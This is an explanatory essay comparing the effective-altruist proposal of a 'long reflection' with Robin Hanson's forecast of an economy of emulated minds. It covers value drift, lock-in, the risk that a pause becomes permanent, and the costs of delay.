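# Is a stable future devoted to reflection better than one in which values change freely? The long reflection and the age of emulated minds compared

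## What are the two futures being compared?

The long reflection is a period, lasting anywhere from centuries to a million years, in which a humanity safe from extinction would put off irreversible choices until it had worked out what is valuable. Philosophers in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, proposed it as a goal. The em era is a period that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, predicts for some time in the next century or so, when software copies of human brains would do almost all the work. Each copy, called an em (short for emulation), reproduces the brain of one particular person and behaves as that person would. In October 2021 a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, compared the two.

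The comparison began with a blog post, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021), which argued that a world that halted irreversible change for centuries might get used to doing without it and never allow it again. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* page lists Stefan Schubert's link to the post under 3 October 2021. A footnote on the same page and at least one bibliography date the post to 20 October, which cannot be right because Schubert had already linked to it.

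Some participants in the thread found Hanson's own forecast more dystopian than the reflection he was attacking. One claimed that Hanson did not want the future to go well by anything like present human values. Hanson answered that he does have values, and that the em era contains much of what he values, probably more than today's world does. Somebody then asked whether he must think ems the better outcome, since he expects them and opposes the reflection. Hanson replied, "I see an unconstrained Age of Em as better than an eternal long reflection." By "unconstrained" he meant lightly regulated. An eternal reflection is one that never reaches its decision, so the static world becomes permanent.

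An interlocutor then tried to write out his preferences in full, from worst to best:

1. extinction
2. an endless reflection
3. an unconstrained em era
4. a century of reflection, then a constrained em era
5. a constrained em era at once

"Constrained" here means that rules protect some chosen set of values. Hanson himself had stated only one step in the list, which ranks the unconstrained em era above the endless reflection. On the rest, he said he lacked "great confidence" that constraints imposed after a long reflection would improve the em era or the ages after it. The interlocutor then asked whether he would accept the order if the reflection did reduce bad outcomes. Hanson replied only that one would also need to add an increase in good outcomes. He did not take up a suggestion that lasting totalitarian rule could replace the unconstrained em era in the list without changing the order.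 Agreeing to that would have conceded far more than anything he said.

His doubt weakens the ranking more than it may seem to. If constraints achieve nothing, a constrained em era is just an em era with some useless rules. The top option on the list is then effectively the same as the middle one, and the century of reflection only delays the same result.

### The long reflection

The case for the long reflection starts from the likelihood of moral error. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, observed in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Aristotle defended slavery as necessary for some people to live well, though he was as clever and morally serious as anyone of his time. If Aristotle could be so wrong, people today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as repellent. If a civilisation settles the galaxy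 before it finds its moral mistakes, it will spread them there.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects this and the other early statements of the idea. The most concise is in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group. It describes a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation, possibly with improved cognitive ability, is devoted to working out what is ultimately of value. The agenda asks whether humanity is ever likely to be in a situation that would warrant such a period, and how anyone would go about it. It gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might be worth delaying until after the reflection.

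Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the idea part of a larger plan in his book The Precipice (2020). He proposed that humanity first reach safety, then reflect, and then fulfil its potential.

Safety here means what Ord calls "existential security", a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some other catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. The risk has to stay low because even a small yearly risk adds up over time. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a nine-in-ten chance of surviving three centuries, the yearly risk must stay below about 1 in 2,800. For the same chance of surviving a million years, it must stay below about 1 in 9.5 million. A much longer reflection therefore requires a much safer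 world to have the same chance of finishing.

Once safe, humanity would reflect, aiming for what Ord calls "a final answer to the question of which is the best kind of future". He also gives two fallbacks, which *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on his book, reproduces at length. If moral questions have true answers, the aim is to find them. If they don't, the aim is whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even convergence proves impossible, the aim is the best available compromise between the remaining views. In an endnote, Ord considers a bargain in which rival worldviews divide the galaxies between them. MacAskill imagined something similar, with one part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and other large parts to pure bliss.

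In the long reflection, MacAskill pictured perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with far more intelligence and technology than anyone has now. During that time they would not move to the stars or build civilisation in any one particular way. He wanted to fix as little as possible in advance and to leave even the method of moral inquiry open. People could still pursue higher intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more free time, because these look good on almost any moral view. He thought it reckless to tell a clever artificial intelligence to find out what is right and then do it. Machines could supply arguments for people to judge, though he allowed for judgement to pass to machines over a very long time.

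Ord would postpone actions that could plausibly lock in substantial parts of the future until after the long reflection. His examples, which Hanson quotes in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, include the genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to take on a wide variety of new biological forms. An em era, in which copied minds fill the economy, would presumably be another clear example.

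It is less clear who would do the reflecting. Ord compares the reflection to the Renaissance, but *Reading List Preview* points out that most people alive at the time took no part in the Renaissance and never agreed to its results. "The long reflection" could mean a debate among ten billion people, as MacAskill describes, or one that a small class of enthusiasts conducts on behalf of everyone else.

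The proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of thousands. Ord guessed "centuries (or more)". The figure in the Global Priorities Institute's agenda is tens of thousands of years. Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical difficulties of artificial intelligence, suggested thousands or millions. MacAskill gave 10,000 years in one interview and "perhaps" a million in another. Ord claimed that so long a time would be worth spending, and none of them treated the number as a forecast of how long moral philosophy will take to finish. MacAskill explained that the period would be short compared with the time available, since Earth has half a billion to a billion years left and the stars will burn for about a hundred trillion. Ten thousand years is a hundred-thousandth of a billion. He compared it to a young person stopping to think for a few minutes before choosing a career.

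All of these writers have a third stage in mind, in which humanity acts on what it has learned. Hanson fears that their proposal would turn into an endless reflection, which none of them recommends. A reader can consistently favour a reflection of some centuries and agree with Hanson that an endless one would be worse than the age of emulated minds.

Critics also object that the stages can't be separated as neatly as the plan requires. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which Hanson quotes, Felix Stocker asked whether anyone could eliminate existential risk without making momentous and irreversible decisions along the way. Decisions about global government or enhancing the human mind seem to be both means to safety and questions the reflection is supposed to settle. Ord offers a guess that the bare minimum of binding international constraints might be enough for safety, without a single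 world state, but neither Stocker nor Hanson believes this.

### The em era

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) starts by assuming that people can scan a human brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then build and run a computer model with the same connections. If this model, called an em, passes signals as the original brain did, it has the original's memories, skills and mental habits. The first scans destroy the brain, and the first people scanned are at the peak of their careers. Hanson assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so ems have human minds with only a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves plenty of work for ems. Given what language models have learned to do since 2016, this now looks like his weakest assumption.

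Most of the strange features of the em era follow from copying. An em is software, so anyone with blank hardware and the right permissions can copy it. The copy shares the original's memories up to that moment and develops separately afterwards. An employer can train one worker and copy her a million times.

The ability to copy workers drives wages down. If an em accountant earns ten times what it costs to run her, anyone who can copy her, including herself, will profit by doing so, and each copy competes for the same work. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage falls close to the cost of the hardware. Hanson expects almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of that cost by the time a thousand people have been scanned and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks. He calls such wages Malthusian, after the economist who held that population grows until it uses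 up any surplus, and he notes that most humans before industry lived on them, as nearly all animals always have. Poor ems need not suffer hunger, pain or illness, since a virtual body doesn't require them, but most would work most of the time, perhaps twelve hours in each day as they experience it.

The same competition decides who gets copied. If one lawyer is slightly better than all the others, there is little reason to run copies of the others. Hanson predicts that most wages will go to the thousand or so most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. Their members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. He expects them to be smart, conscientious, religious, usually married, and good at getting up in the morning. At any moment, most ems would be short-lived copies. An em might start the day by splitting off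 a copy for one task, and the copy would end or retire when the task was done. Hanson thinks ems would mostly see the end of such a copy as something like an evening they won't remember, not as death.

Ems can also run at different speeds, and the cost of running one rises roughly in proportion to its speed. The typical em in the forecast thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences a thousand years in one calendar year.

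The economy would also grow faster. Growth today is limited by a shortage of workers, who take about twenty years to raise. In an em economy, factories produce labour as fast as machines, and Hanson estimates that total output would double every few weeks. At one doubling every four weeks, the economy would be about eight thousand times larger after a year.

Hanson estimates the size and length of the era from a pattern in history. Foraging, farming and industry each had larger groups and faster growth than the era before, with a roughly similar total number of people. If the pattern continues, he estimates that the next era will have groups of about a trillion, an economy that doubles in less than a month, and a duration of one or two years. He is extrapolating from three cases and offers the estimates only as a rough guide. Ordinary humans lose most of their jobs and live comfortably at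 the margins. They would experience the whole era as a couple of years, while the typical em would experience it as one or two thousand.

He says little about what comes after the em era, which makes the comparison in the forum thread lopsided. The thread compares a single period with an endless reflection, which by definition would last for the rest of history. Preferring the unconstrained em era means also preferring whatever follows it, and nobody in the thread described what that would be.

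The speed of ems also makes the two futures less distinct. The definition of the long reflection doesn't require the people who reflect to have biological brains, and ems at the typical speed would get through 10,000 years of debate in ten calendar years. They would need time away from work to do this, though, and in the forecast they are working.

### Value change, value drift and lock-in

Both sides expect people's values to change if nobody prevents it. Value change means any change over generations in what people care about, for better or worse. The spread of the belief that slavery is wrong was value change, and so was whatever had led earlier societies to accept slavery.

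Value drift is value change that nobody chose and that did not result from good reasons. Hanson's history of the industrial era contains an example. He argues that farming societies needed heavy cultural pressure to make foragers live as farmers. As people grew rich, the pressure eased and many attitudes moved back towards those of foragers. On his account, the farmers' values weakened because they became less necessary, not because anyone refuted them.

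Values can also spread because the people who hold them survive, grow or get copied more than others do. This is selected change, and it would happen extremely fast in the em era. A firm that copies its best engineer ten thousand times for her engineering skill also gets ten thousand more people who share her views on family, God and leisure. Those views spread without anyone choosing them or arguing for them, so this also counts as drift. Hanson doubts that moral progress played a much larger role in earlier value changes than it would in this one, which is why he is calm about what ems will care about.

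Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes practically impossible to dislodge. The long reflection is supposed to prevent lock-in, but a reflection that never ended would be a case of it. Lock-in could also arise in the em era. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and fill positions of trust with copies of himself. How much lock-in one sees in either future depends on what "practically impossible" means. When a participant in the thread distinguished changes that are hard to reverse from changes that are irreversible in principle, Hanson replied that the difference depends on how much cost and coordination reversal would take. He added that it is unclear whether anything short of total extinction is irreversible if enough of both is allowed. If he is right, the instruction to avoid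 irreversible choices means little until someone specifies how much cost and coordination a reversal must take for a choice to count as irreversible.

### Three questions in one dispute

People in the thread often failed to address each other's arguments because they were answering different questions: what would happen, what anybody could do about it, and which outcome would be better. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

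*The Age of Em* is nearly all about what would happen. Hanson assumes that emulation is cheap and applies standard results from economics and other sciences to one area of life after another. In each case he chooses the most likely assumption, or the simplest where that makes the analysis easier. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. The low wages and the thousand clans are therefore his forecast of what happens if nobody steers, not a future he wrote down as a wish. MacAskill and Ord, by contrast, say that the long reflection ought to happen, and neither claims that it is the likely course of events. Hanson came under pressure to turn his forecast into a preference when a participant in the thread pointed out this mismatch.

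Bringing about either the reflection or a constrained em era would depend on global coordination. Hanson writes in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* that holding back all practically irreversible change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. In the book he allows that strong global coordination could also limit the copying of ems, and so keep wages up, but it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Anyone who rejects the reflection because the world cannot coordinate should therefore also be wary of the constrained em era, which would take less coordination than a general halt but still a great deal. Ems would also come first unless somebody delayed them, because Hanson estimates that they could arrive within about a century, while the reflection cannot begin until humanity is secure and then needs centuries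 more.

Whether one future would be better than the other is a separate question from whether either is possible. A person can think an endless reflection unachievable and still judge it better than the em era, or think the em era almost certain and deplore it. The interlocutor wanted a judgement of this kind when he asked Hanson to suppose that the reflection worked. Hanson's doubts about constraints concerned influence. His one flat statement of preference, for the unconstrained em era over the endless reflection, concerned value, and he based it on what he himself values. Someone who cares most about present human ways of life, or who trusts only the values people would reach after long thought, could accept every detail of his forecast and still prefer the reflection.

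## Could a pause for reflection become permanent?

Hanson prefers the em era to an endless reflection, but this counts against the long reflection only if a pause intended to be temporary might become permanent. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, he argued that this could well happen, even if nobody wanted it at the outset.

### How the pause could lose its ending

Hanson begins with ordinary change, in which people make many small local choices that tend to go the same way because their actions, expectations and wishes are correlated. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change so broad and deep that reversing it would take enormous resources, even where reversal is possible in principle. For example, no authority decided that towns should depend on the car, but people bought cars, shops moved to where drivers could park, and going back to the towns of 1900 would now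 mean rebuilding most of them. Hanson thinks such change is quite common. A ban on a few dramatic projects, such as settling other stars, would not prevent most of it.

Stopping gradual change for centuries would mean supervising ordinary life. Hanson sees nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics as exceptional, localised dangers, and a limited agreement might deal with each. Gradual change comes from everywhere, so a body that prevented it would deserve the name "world government". A participant in the forum thread gave an example of what such a government would have to forbid. If researchers could stop biological ageing within a century, an ageless population might be an irreversible change, for good or ill. The reflection would therefore have to permit research on Alzheimer's disease while outlawing anything that carried people past 120, for millennia. Another participant thought a pause less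 far-fetched, and imagined a moratorium of some decades on the most powerful AI, which governments would extend until they reached a consensus. Hanson's argument leaves room for such a moratorium, because he objects to a general halt lasting centuries but allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

Such a halt would itself transform society, including what people think about change. The government would allow only the changes that philosophical discussion required. People would get used to a static world, and Hanson expects many to see it as proper and even ideal. Stocker gives a reason to expect the philosophers to agree. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the reflection might defend the halt because their society depended on it. Their values would then have drifted, even though the reflection was set up to guard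 against drift.

Finally, people have to agree to end the regime. If that takes a strong consensus, a small group can block every proposal, and Hanson sees "a very real possibility" that the regime continues forever.

A veto alone is more likely to delay the end of the pause than to make the pause permanent. Suppose that ending the pause needs the consent of twenty blocs of countries, and each is 90% likely to consent at any one vote. All twenty consent only about 12% of the time. But if the blocs decide afresh at each vote, the chance that at least one of twenty votes succeeds is over 90%, and a reflection of thousands of years has time for far more votes than that. The pause becomes permanent only if the same blocs refuse every time, so the argument depends mostly on habituation to explain why they would.

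Whether the pause becomes permanent also depends on the rule for ending it. If the pause ended on a fixed date unless a consensus renewed it, a small group could block its renewal instead of its end. But that group could also cut the reflection short before people had learned anything from it, and a population that had come to love the static world might rewrite the rule.

People might also keep reflecting because they enjoyed it. Stocker asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it could run a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years. He also doubts that there is one answer to find. The classical and Christian ideals of a good society both contain much that is plainly good, and two thousand years of shared history have not reconciled them. If reflection must continue until such views agree, it could go on forever. Ord proposes a compromise as a fallback for this case, but someone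 has to declare that agreement has failed, and anyone who enjoys the debate can ask for more time.

One reply in the forum thread disputed Hanson's first step, arguing that a reflection could permit very many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, provided that it kept a core of truth-seeking and forbade whatever is irreversible even in principle. Hanson doubted that anything short of extinction is irreversible in that sense, but space settlement may be a better candidate than he admits. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at nearly the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Nobody could catch these craft, so a later generation could change what they did on arrival only if the machines on board still accepted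 instructions from home.

The reply therefore works. A short list of forbidden acts needs much less policing than a general halt, and people would have less to get used to because life under it would not be static. But the list would allow most of what Ord wanted to postpone, including genetic improvement, which a society could in principle undo over a few generations, and an em economy, which it could switch off. Some proposals for reflection make this trade and abandon the static world altogether.

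Other participants doubted that a static world would feel strange. Most of human history was nearly static compared with the time since the Industrial Revolution, and archaeologists find stretches of tens or hundreds of thousands of years in which technology hardly seems to change. Conservative politics and local opposition to new building suggest that many people still want stability. This makes both a long pause and a permanent one more plausible, since a species that settles comfortably into stasis is more likely to stay there. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because Stone Age people were not holding back inventions they already had. Their stasis needed no enforcement, and it ended when some groups found other ways to live and there was no world government to forbid them.

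### Reaching safety without using up the choices

Hanson assumes that humanity is safe and asks what the pause would do to it. Stocker thinks that reaching safety would already settle some of the questions meant for the reflection. His main example is nuclear war, which he considers the best understood of Ord's risks. The danger is political, and removing it would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or one dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

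Stocker considers suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of creating suffering on an astronomical scale, such as under a slave-owning oligarchy that rules a galaxy. The long reflection requires humanity to reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing before making any decision that might raise an s-risk. Stocker finds it hard to believe that anyone could keep to that order.

This shows that some momentous choices must come early, but not that all of them would be permanent. Stocker treats permanence as a matter of degree. He says humanity may be able to repair environmental damage but perhaps not undo a redesign of human beings or certain political reforms. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* page draws a more moderate conclusion from his objection and Hanson's. It suggests that lowering existential risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that it may make no sense to describe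 them as two separate stages, with one always taking precedence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Aldred's (2024) *Long Reflection Reading List*, also doubts that reflection is a distinct phase, and suggests it could continue into the deep future and take up new questions as they arise.

Keeping the pause going would also be hard. At twenty years to a generation, a pause of 10,000 years would require five hundred generations to give up gains of their own for people more remote from them than the builders of the Pyramids are from us. Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be caryatids, holding up a floor for others to dance on. Longer lives would help, because most people could then expect to see the end of the reflection, but people would also have to decide during the reflection whether to extend life that far.

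Some groups would have reason to cheat by leaving early if being first to explore the galaxy were worth more to them than their share of the benefit from waiting. Everyone else can see this, so everyone expects the reflection to fail, which makes it even less worth waiting for. Stocker concludes that its chance of completion falls to zero unless authoritarian institutions prevent people from acting in their own interest. His conclusion is too strong as it stands, because it requires that a group could leave unnoticed, that nobody could stop it, and that being first is worth a great deal. A treaty with good inspection might rule out at least the first two conditions, though inspecting every launch site for ten thousand years would already amount to a good part of the world government that Hanson describes.

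Stocker expects the pause to break early, while Hanson fears that it will last too long. Both may be right, depending on the regime that enforces the pause. A weak regime would break, but one strong enough to catch every defector for thousands of years could also resist people who simply wanted the pause to end.

Stocker thinks the best counter-argument is that the reflection might be short. All human thought so far amounts to something like 10^36 computing operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 in a second. If moral answers come from computing power, a machine might find them in days. He is not satisfied, because humanity could make irreversible mistakes while building the machine, and because a reflection of a few days would not be the long middle stage of history that Ord describes. Only the first objection matters to someone who cares about the result. The counter-argument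 is quite strong against Hanson, since nobody gets used to a static world in a week. Fast ems would provide less protection, because they would live through every year of the debate, however little calendar time it took, and could grow as attached to it as anyone else.

### What waiting costs

Even a pause that ended on time might sacrifice too much. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss from delay by counting the lives that would never be lived. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. Computers built around one star could perform perhaps 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer, so the supercluster could support about 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay forgoes about 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second. The loss is still more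 than 10^13 lives a second if we count only biological humans, at ten billion to a star. By the larger estimate, a reflection of 10,000 years would forgo 10^40 lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that delay matters little compared with existential risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years. A total utilitarian, who holds that the best future has the greatest sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives, would therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. A reflection of 10,000 years would take up 0.001% of a billion years, and one of a million years would take up 0.1%.

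A participant in the forum thread saw this as a defence of the long reflection, arguing that an existential disaster need not kill anyone if it permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Later and wiser people might judge a superintelligence launched with the values of 2025 to be such a disaster. If so, a wise and capable society would wait millennia before launching one.

This answers the charge of waste, but it is a much weaker answer to Hanson, because an endless reflection would also permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. A one-point increase in the chance of getting stuck cancels a one-point reduction in the chance of a bad launch, and is as great a loss as ten million years of delay. Writers often conflate these two losses. The EA Forum Wiki's *Astronomical waste* notes that people who use the phrase typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, although Bostrom's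 subtitle refers to the loss from delay. On his figures, delay is a small loss, and he most wants to avoid a failure to expand at all.

The pause also can't be credited with the safety that has to come before it. Participants in the thread pointed out that humanity would have settled the danger from advanced AI, one way or the other, long before a reflection of several centuries ended. They added that waiting could raise some risks, because a civilisation that stays around one star remains exposed to every local disaster. The pause can still reduce the risk of choosing wrongly what to do with a safe future, but a defender has to show that this reduction is greater than the chance that the pause never ends.

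Bostrom's exchange rate is open to revision. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks another species would probably build a civilisation on Earth eventually if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction could be worth around 75% less than it first appears. The ten million years would then fall to two and a half million, still far longer than most proposed reflections.

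The moral assumptions matter more. Bostrom's result requires that a person's welfare counts no less when many others are also happy or when that person lives later, though he thinks both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. He also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist, and the absence of possible people is no loss. If some people now alive could survive to enjoy the settlement of space, this view gives them a strong reason to want speed as well as safety. A 10,000-year pause would be close to the worst policy for them, especially if it delayed the life extension they would need to live to its end.

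### How institutions could last for millions of years

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-term effects of AI, had argued that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. Hanson's "forever" may still sound like an exaggeration, since no government has lasted even a few thousand years without great change. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky listed his claim about stability among the weakest points of his case. He called his account "pretty hand-wavy", and the only technical support he could link to was a set of informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Hanson had criticised him on this point on his blog.

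Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argued the case at length in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is software that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. MacAskill retells their argument with the example of a world government that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The government trains an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It builds all military and police machines to obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to the AGI, and it stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the government reloads the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this check to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

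The other mechanisms in his essay remove things that have ended regimes in the past. A digital ruler need not die, and if Stalin had been able to copy himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with Stalins. Children grow up with different values from their parents, but a government that designs its citizens can choose their preferences, and it may then need no surveillance because nobody wants to rebel. A zealot could also edit his own mind so that no evidence would ever shake his faith. New inventions would stop upsetting the political order once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could. A world government has no foreign rivals to defeat it. Even without one, if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first division of them among rival powers might last indefinitely.

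Nobody needs all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to 1.3 million years. But the risk of failure also accumulates. If the leaders had a 5% chance of losing power in each period, they would get through all seventeen only about 42% of the time. To last indefinitely, they would also have to use the technology to make each period much safer than the one before.

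MacAskill is thinking mainly of dictators and dominant powers. A long reflection that kept its own rules would postpone most of these tools, including designed citizens, edited minds and unlimited lifespans, because using them would be irreversible. It would therefore lack the best means of becoming permanent. People would still die, and their children would still disagree with them. Hanson's mechanism would still operate, because habit doesn't depend on technology, but habit alone has never kept a society unchanged for a million years while its members could see how to change it.

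An AGI that enforced the pause would make it far more likely to become permanent, but could also ensure that it ended. If the constitution for the reflection set an end date, the AGI would enforce that date as reliably as it had punished early defectors, whatever the population had come to prefer. The same reliability would make a badly written condition dangerous. If the pause were set to end "when humanity agrees", and humanity never agreed, the AGI would maintain it for as long as its hardware lasted.

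MacAskill expects the objection that history has been in constant flux. He answers that a roulette wheel also spins unpredictably until the ball drops into one slot and stays there. The comparison shows how constant change could end, but not that history resembles a roulette wheel. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes three claims in MacAskill's earlier book as contentious: that society is now unusually easy to shape, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity. Hanson agreed with most of that book, but in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he complained that MacAskill mixed things up when writing about lock-in.

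The definition has since become looser still. *AGI and Lock-in* counts a feature of society as locked in once uncertainty about its long-run form has fallen greatly, even if society goes on changing. MacAskill accepts that no sharp line separates this from other cases in which early events shape later ones. An argument for lock-in in this broad sense is therefore weaker evidence that a static regime would last forever. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, a reader's response, finds the arguments surprisingly robust but adds that some events may fix much about the future in ways nobody can predict.

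MacAskill says he is not confident that any of these developments will happen. He expects the variance in the possible values for the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. A constitution enforced by an AGI would work only if people could give the AGI a complicated goal and have it keep that goal, but his other mechanisms don't require this. Rulers who never died could still hold on to power, and if star systems are easy to defend, he thinks the first division of them would shape the future by default.

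### How large a chance of getting stuck is acceptable?

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the arguments combine. Let a good outcome be worth 1, and a failed or stuck one 0. Without a reflection, suppose the chance of a good outcome is 30%. With a reflection that ends, suppose it is 50%. Let *s* be the chance that the reflection never ends. The reflection then has an expected value of (1 − *s*) × 0.5, and going ahead without it has an expected value of 0.3. The reflection pays only if

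(1 − *s*) × 0.5 > 0.3

which means that *s* must be below 40%. In general, if a completed reflection raises the chance of a good outcome from *p* to *q*, the limit on *s* is 1 − *p*/*q*.

The 40% limit covers the whole reflection, so it is stricter than it sounds. If the pause has the same small chance of becoming permanent in each century, the limit per century depends heavily on how long the reflection is meant to last.

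| Planned length of reflection | Share of a billion-year future lost to delay | Highest tolerable chance, per century, of becoming permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 0.00003% | about 16% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | about 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.1% | about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

The loss from delay is small in every row, so the illustration can omit it. The chance per century would probably rise as successive generations got used to the pause, which would further weaken the case for the longer plans.

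The improvement from 30% to 50% is probably the most disputed input. Hanson was not confident that constraints imposed after a long reflection would improve the em era at all. If he is right, *q* is no higher than *p*, and any chance of getting stuck is too high. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, warned that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, so *q* could even be lower than *p*. A rise from 30% to only 35% would lower the limit on *s* to about 14%. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too flawed, especially at philosophy, to be ready for very powerful technologies, and that correcting these flaws will take a long process that may not succeed. Someone who agrees might put *p* at 10%. If reflection still raised it to 50%, the limit on *s* would be 80%. Facts about institutions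 can't settle the value of *q*, which depends on whether long reflection finds better values.

People also disagree about how much a stuck world would be worth. One participant in the forum thread found Hanson's permanent regime worrying but preferred it to several alternatives, including AI destroying humanity and severe value drift among ems. If a stuck world is worth 0.2 instead of 0, the limit rises to about 67%. At 0.3 there is no limit, because getting stuck is then no worse than the gamble it replaces. A stuck world full of misery could be worth less than nothing, and at −0.5 the limit falls to 20%.

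It is less obvious how Stocker's worry about defectors fits in. If somebody breaks the pause early and the world returns to its original 30% chance, the limit on *s* stays at 40%. Such a failure makes the reflection matter less, but doesn't make it a mistake. It becomes a mistake if the attempt leaves the world worse off than before, for instance because the first group to defect takes the galaxy, or because the authoritarian institutions built to stop defectors outlive the pause.

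The 30% figure also includes an unstated risk of getting stuck. MacAskill thinks that institutions enforced by AGI, or an initial division of the stars, could fix the future within a lifetime with no reflection at all, and Hanson expects strong central rule to be more feasible among ems. Anyone who fears an endless reflection because of lock-in should therefore also lower *p*, which raises the risk of getting stuck that a reflection can carry and still be the better choice.

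## Why does Hanson accept that our descendants will have other values?

Hanson expects our descendants to hold values that most people now alive would find strange or repellent, and he would let them. Advocates of a long reflection think a future guided by the wrong values would be a disaster, perhaps as bad as extinction, but Hanson disagrees. He has argued for his view in posts and talks since 2009, and his arguments vary a good deal in quality.

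Hanson went through most of his reasons in 2023, in a series of recorded conversations about AI. The game designer Frank Lantz edited and compressed the conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, so his account is a guide to Hanson's arguments but not to his exact words.

### How far have values already changed?

In Hanson's account, people's values changed when foragers became farmers, and again when farmers became industrial workers. Farming brought hierarchy, obedience and respect for authority. Wealth later brought back some forager attitudes, mostly outside work, such as a taste for travel, art, sexual freedom and a say in group decisions. At work, people still follow farmers' values, and do so more strictly than farmers did.

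The writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked Hanson what people from the ancient world would dislike about the present. Hanson answered, in Lantz's paraphrase, that we no longer worship their gods or honour our family lines, and that we talk back to authority, indulge ourselves, and put romance before duty to family.

Hanson thinks values have changed mostly through selection among cultures. He thinks argument has done little, because people mostly go along with whatever their world has become. The move from foraging to farming fits this account well. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they multiplied and foragers retreated. Farming also brought slavery, strict social ranks and epidemic disease, though nobody had chosen this combination.

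Selection explains the move from farming to industrial values less well. By Hanson's own account, attitudes relaxed because people grew rich, and this took only a few generations inside the same societies, without anyone having to die out first. He concedes much of this in a later post, *Fear Change* (2025), where he says that less successful cultures did copy more successful ones over the last few centuries, but that activists within cultures seem to have started much of the change in values. Some lasting differences also seem to come from neither selection nor wealth. For example, far more people have been vegetarian in India than in southern China for centuries, although the climate and crops are similar.

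So selection probably explains the first great change in values and only part of the second. Hanson's claim that argument did not cause most of either change is better supported.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubted that people's deepest values had changed at all. She suggested that people in different ages might want different things as means to the same end, happiness. Mowshowitz made a similar point about religion. Much ancient worship was a bargain, and a worshipper of Apollo who learned that the bargain no longer worked might give it up without any change in what he cared about. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He added that people are bad at telling their ends from their means. For example, someone who wants both to make profits and to be liked may be unable to say which is the means to the other.

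He also asked what would count as keeping a value. A person who likes a certain song might not mind losing it if people still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop if people still liked music, or even losing music if people still enjoyed something as difficult and expressive. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect present values, but it also weakens his claim that values changed hugely in the past. If the value is enjoying "something difficult and expressive", it has survived since people lived in caves, and very little has changed. His claim depends on describing values in detail, as people do when they worry about losing them.

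Biology may have held past change within limits. Every human society so far has consisted of people with much the same brains, and one could think that a forager of 150,000 years ago, a modern office worker and an em differ little on any absolute scale. Hanson puts more weight on anthropologists' findings about how varied human cultures are. Both views are consistent with the same history, but they lead to different predictions, because 150,000 years of change within biological limits is little evidence of what will happen once engineers can remove those limits.

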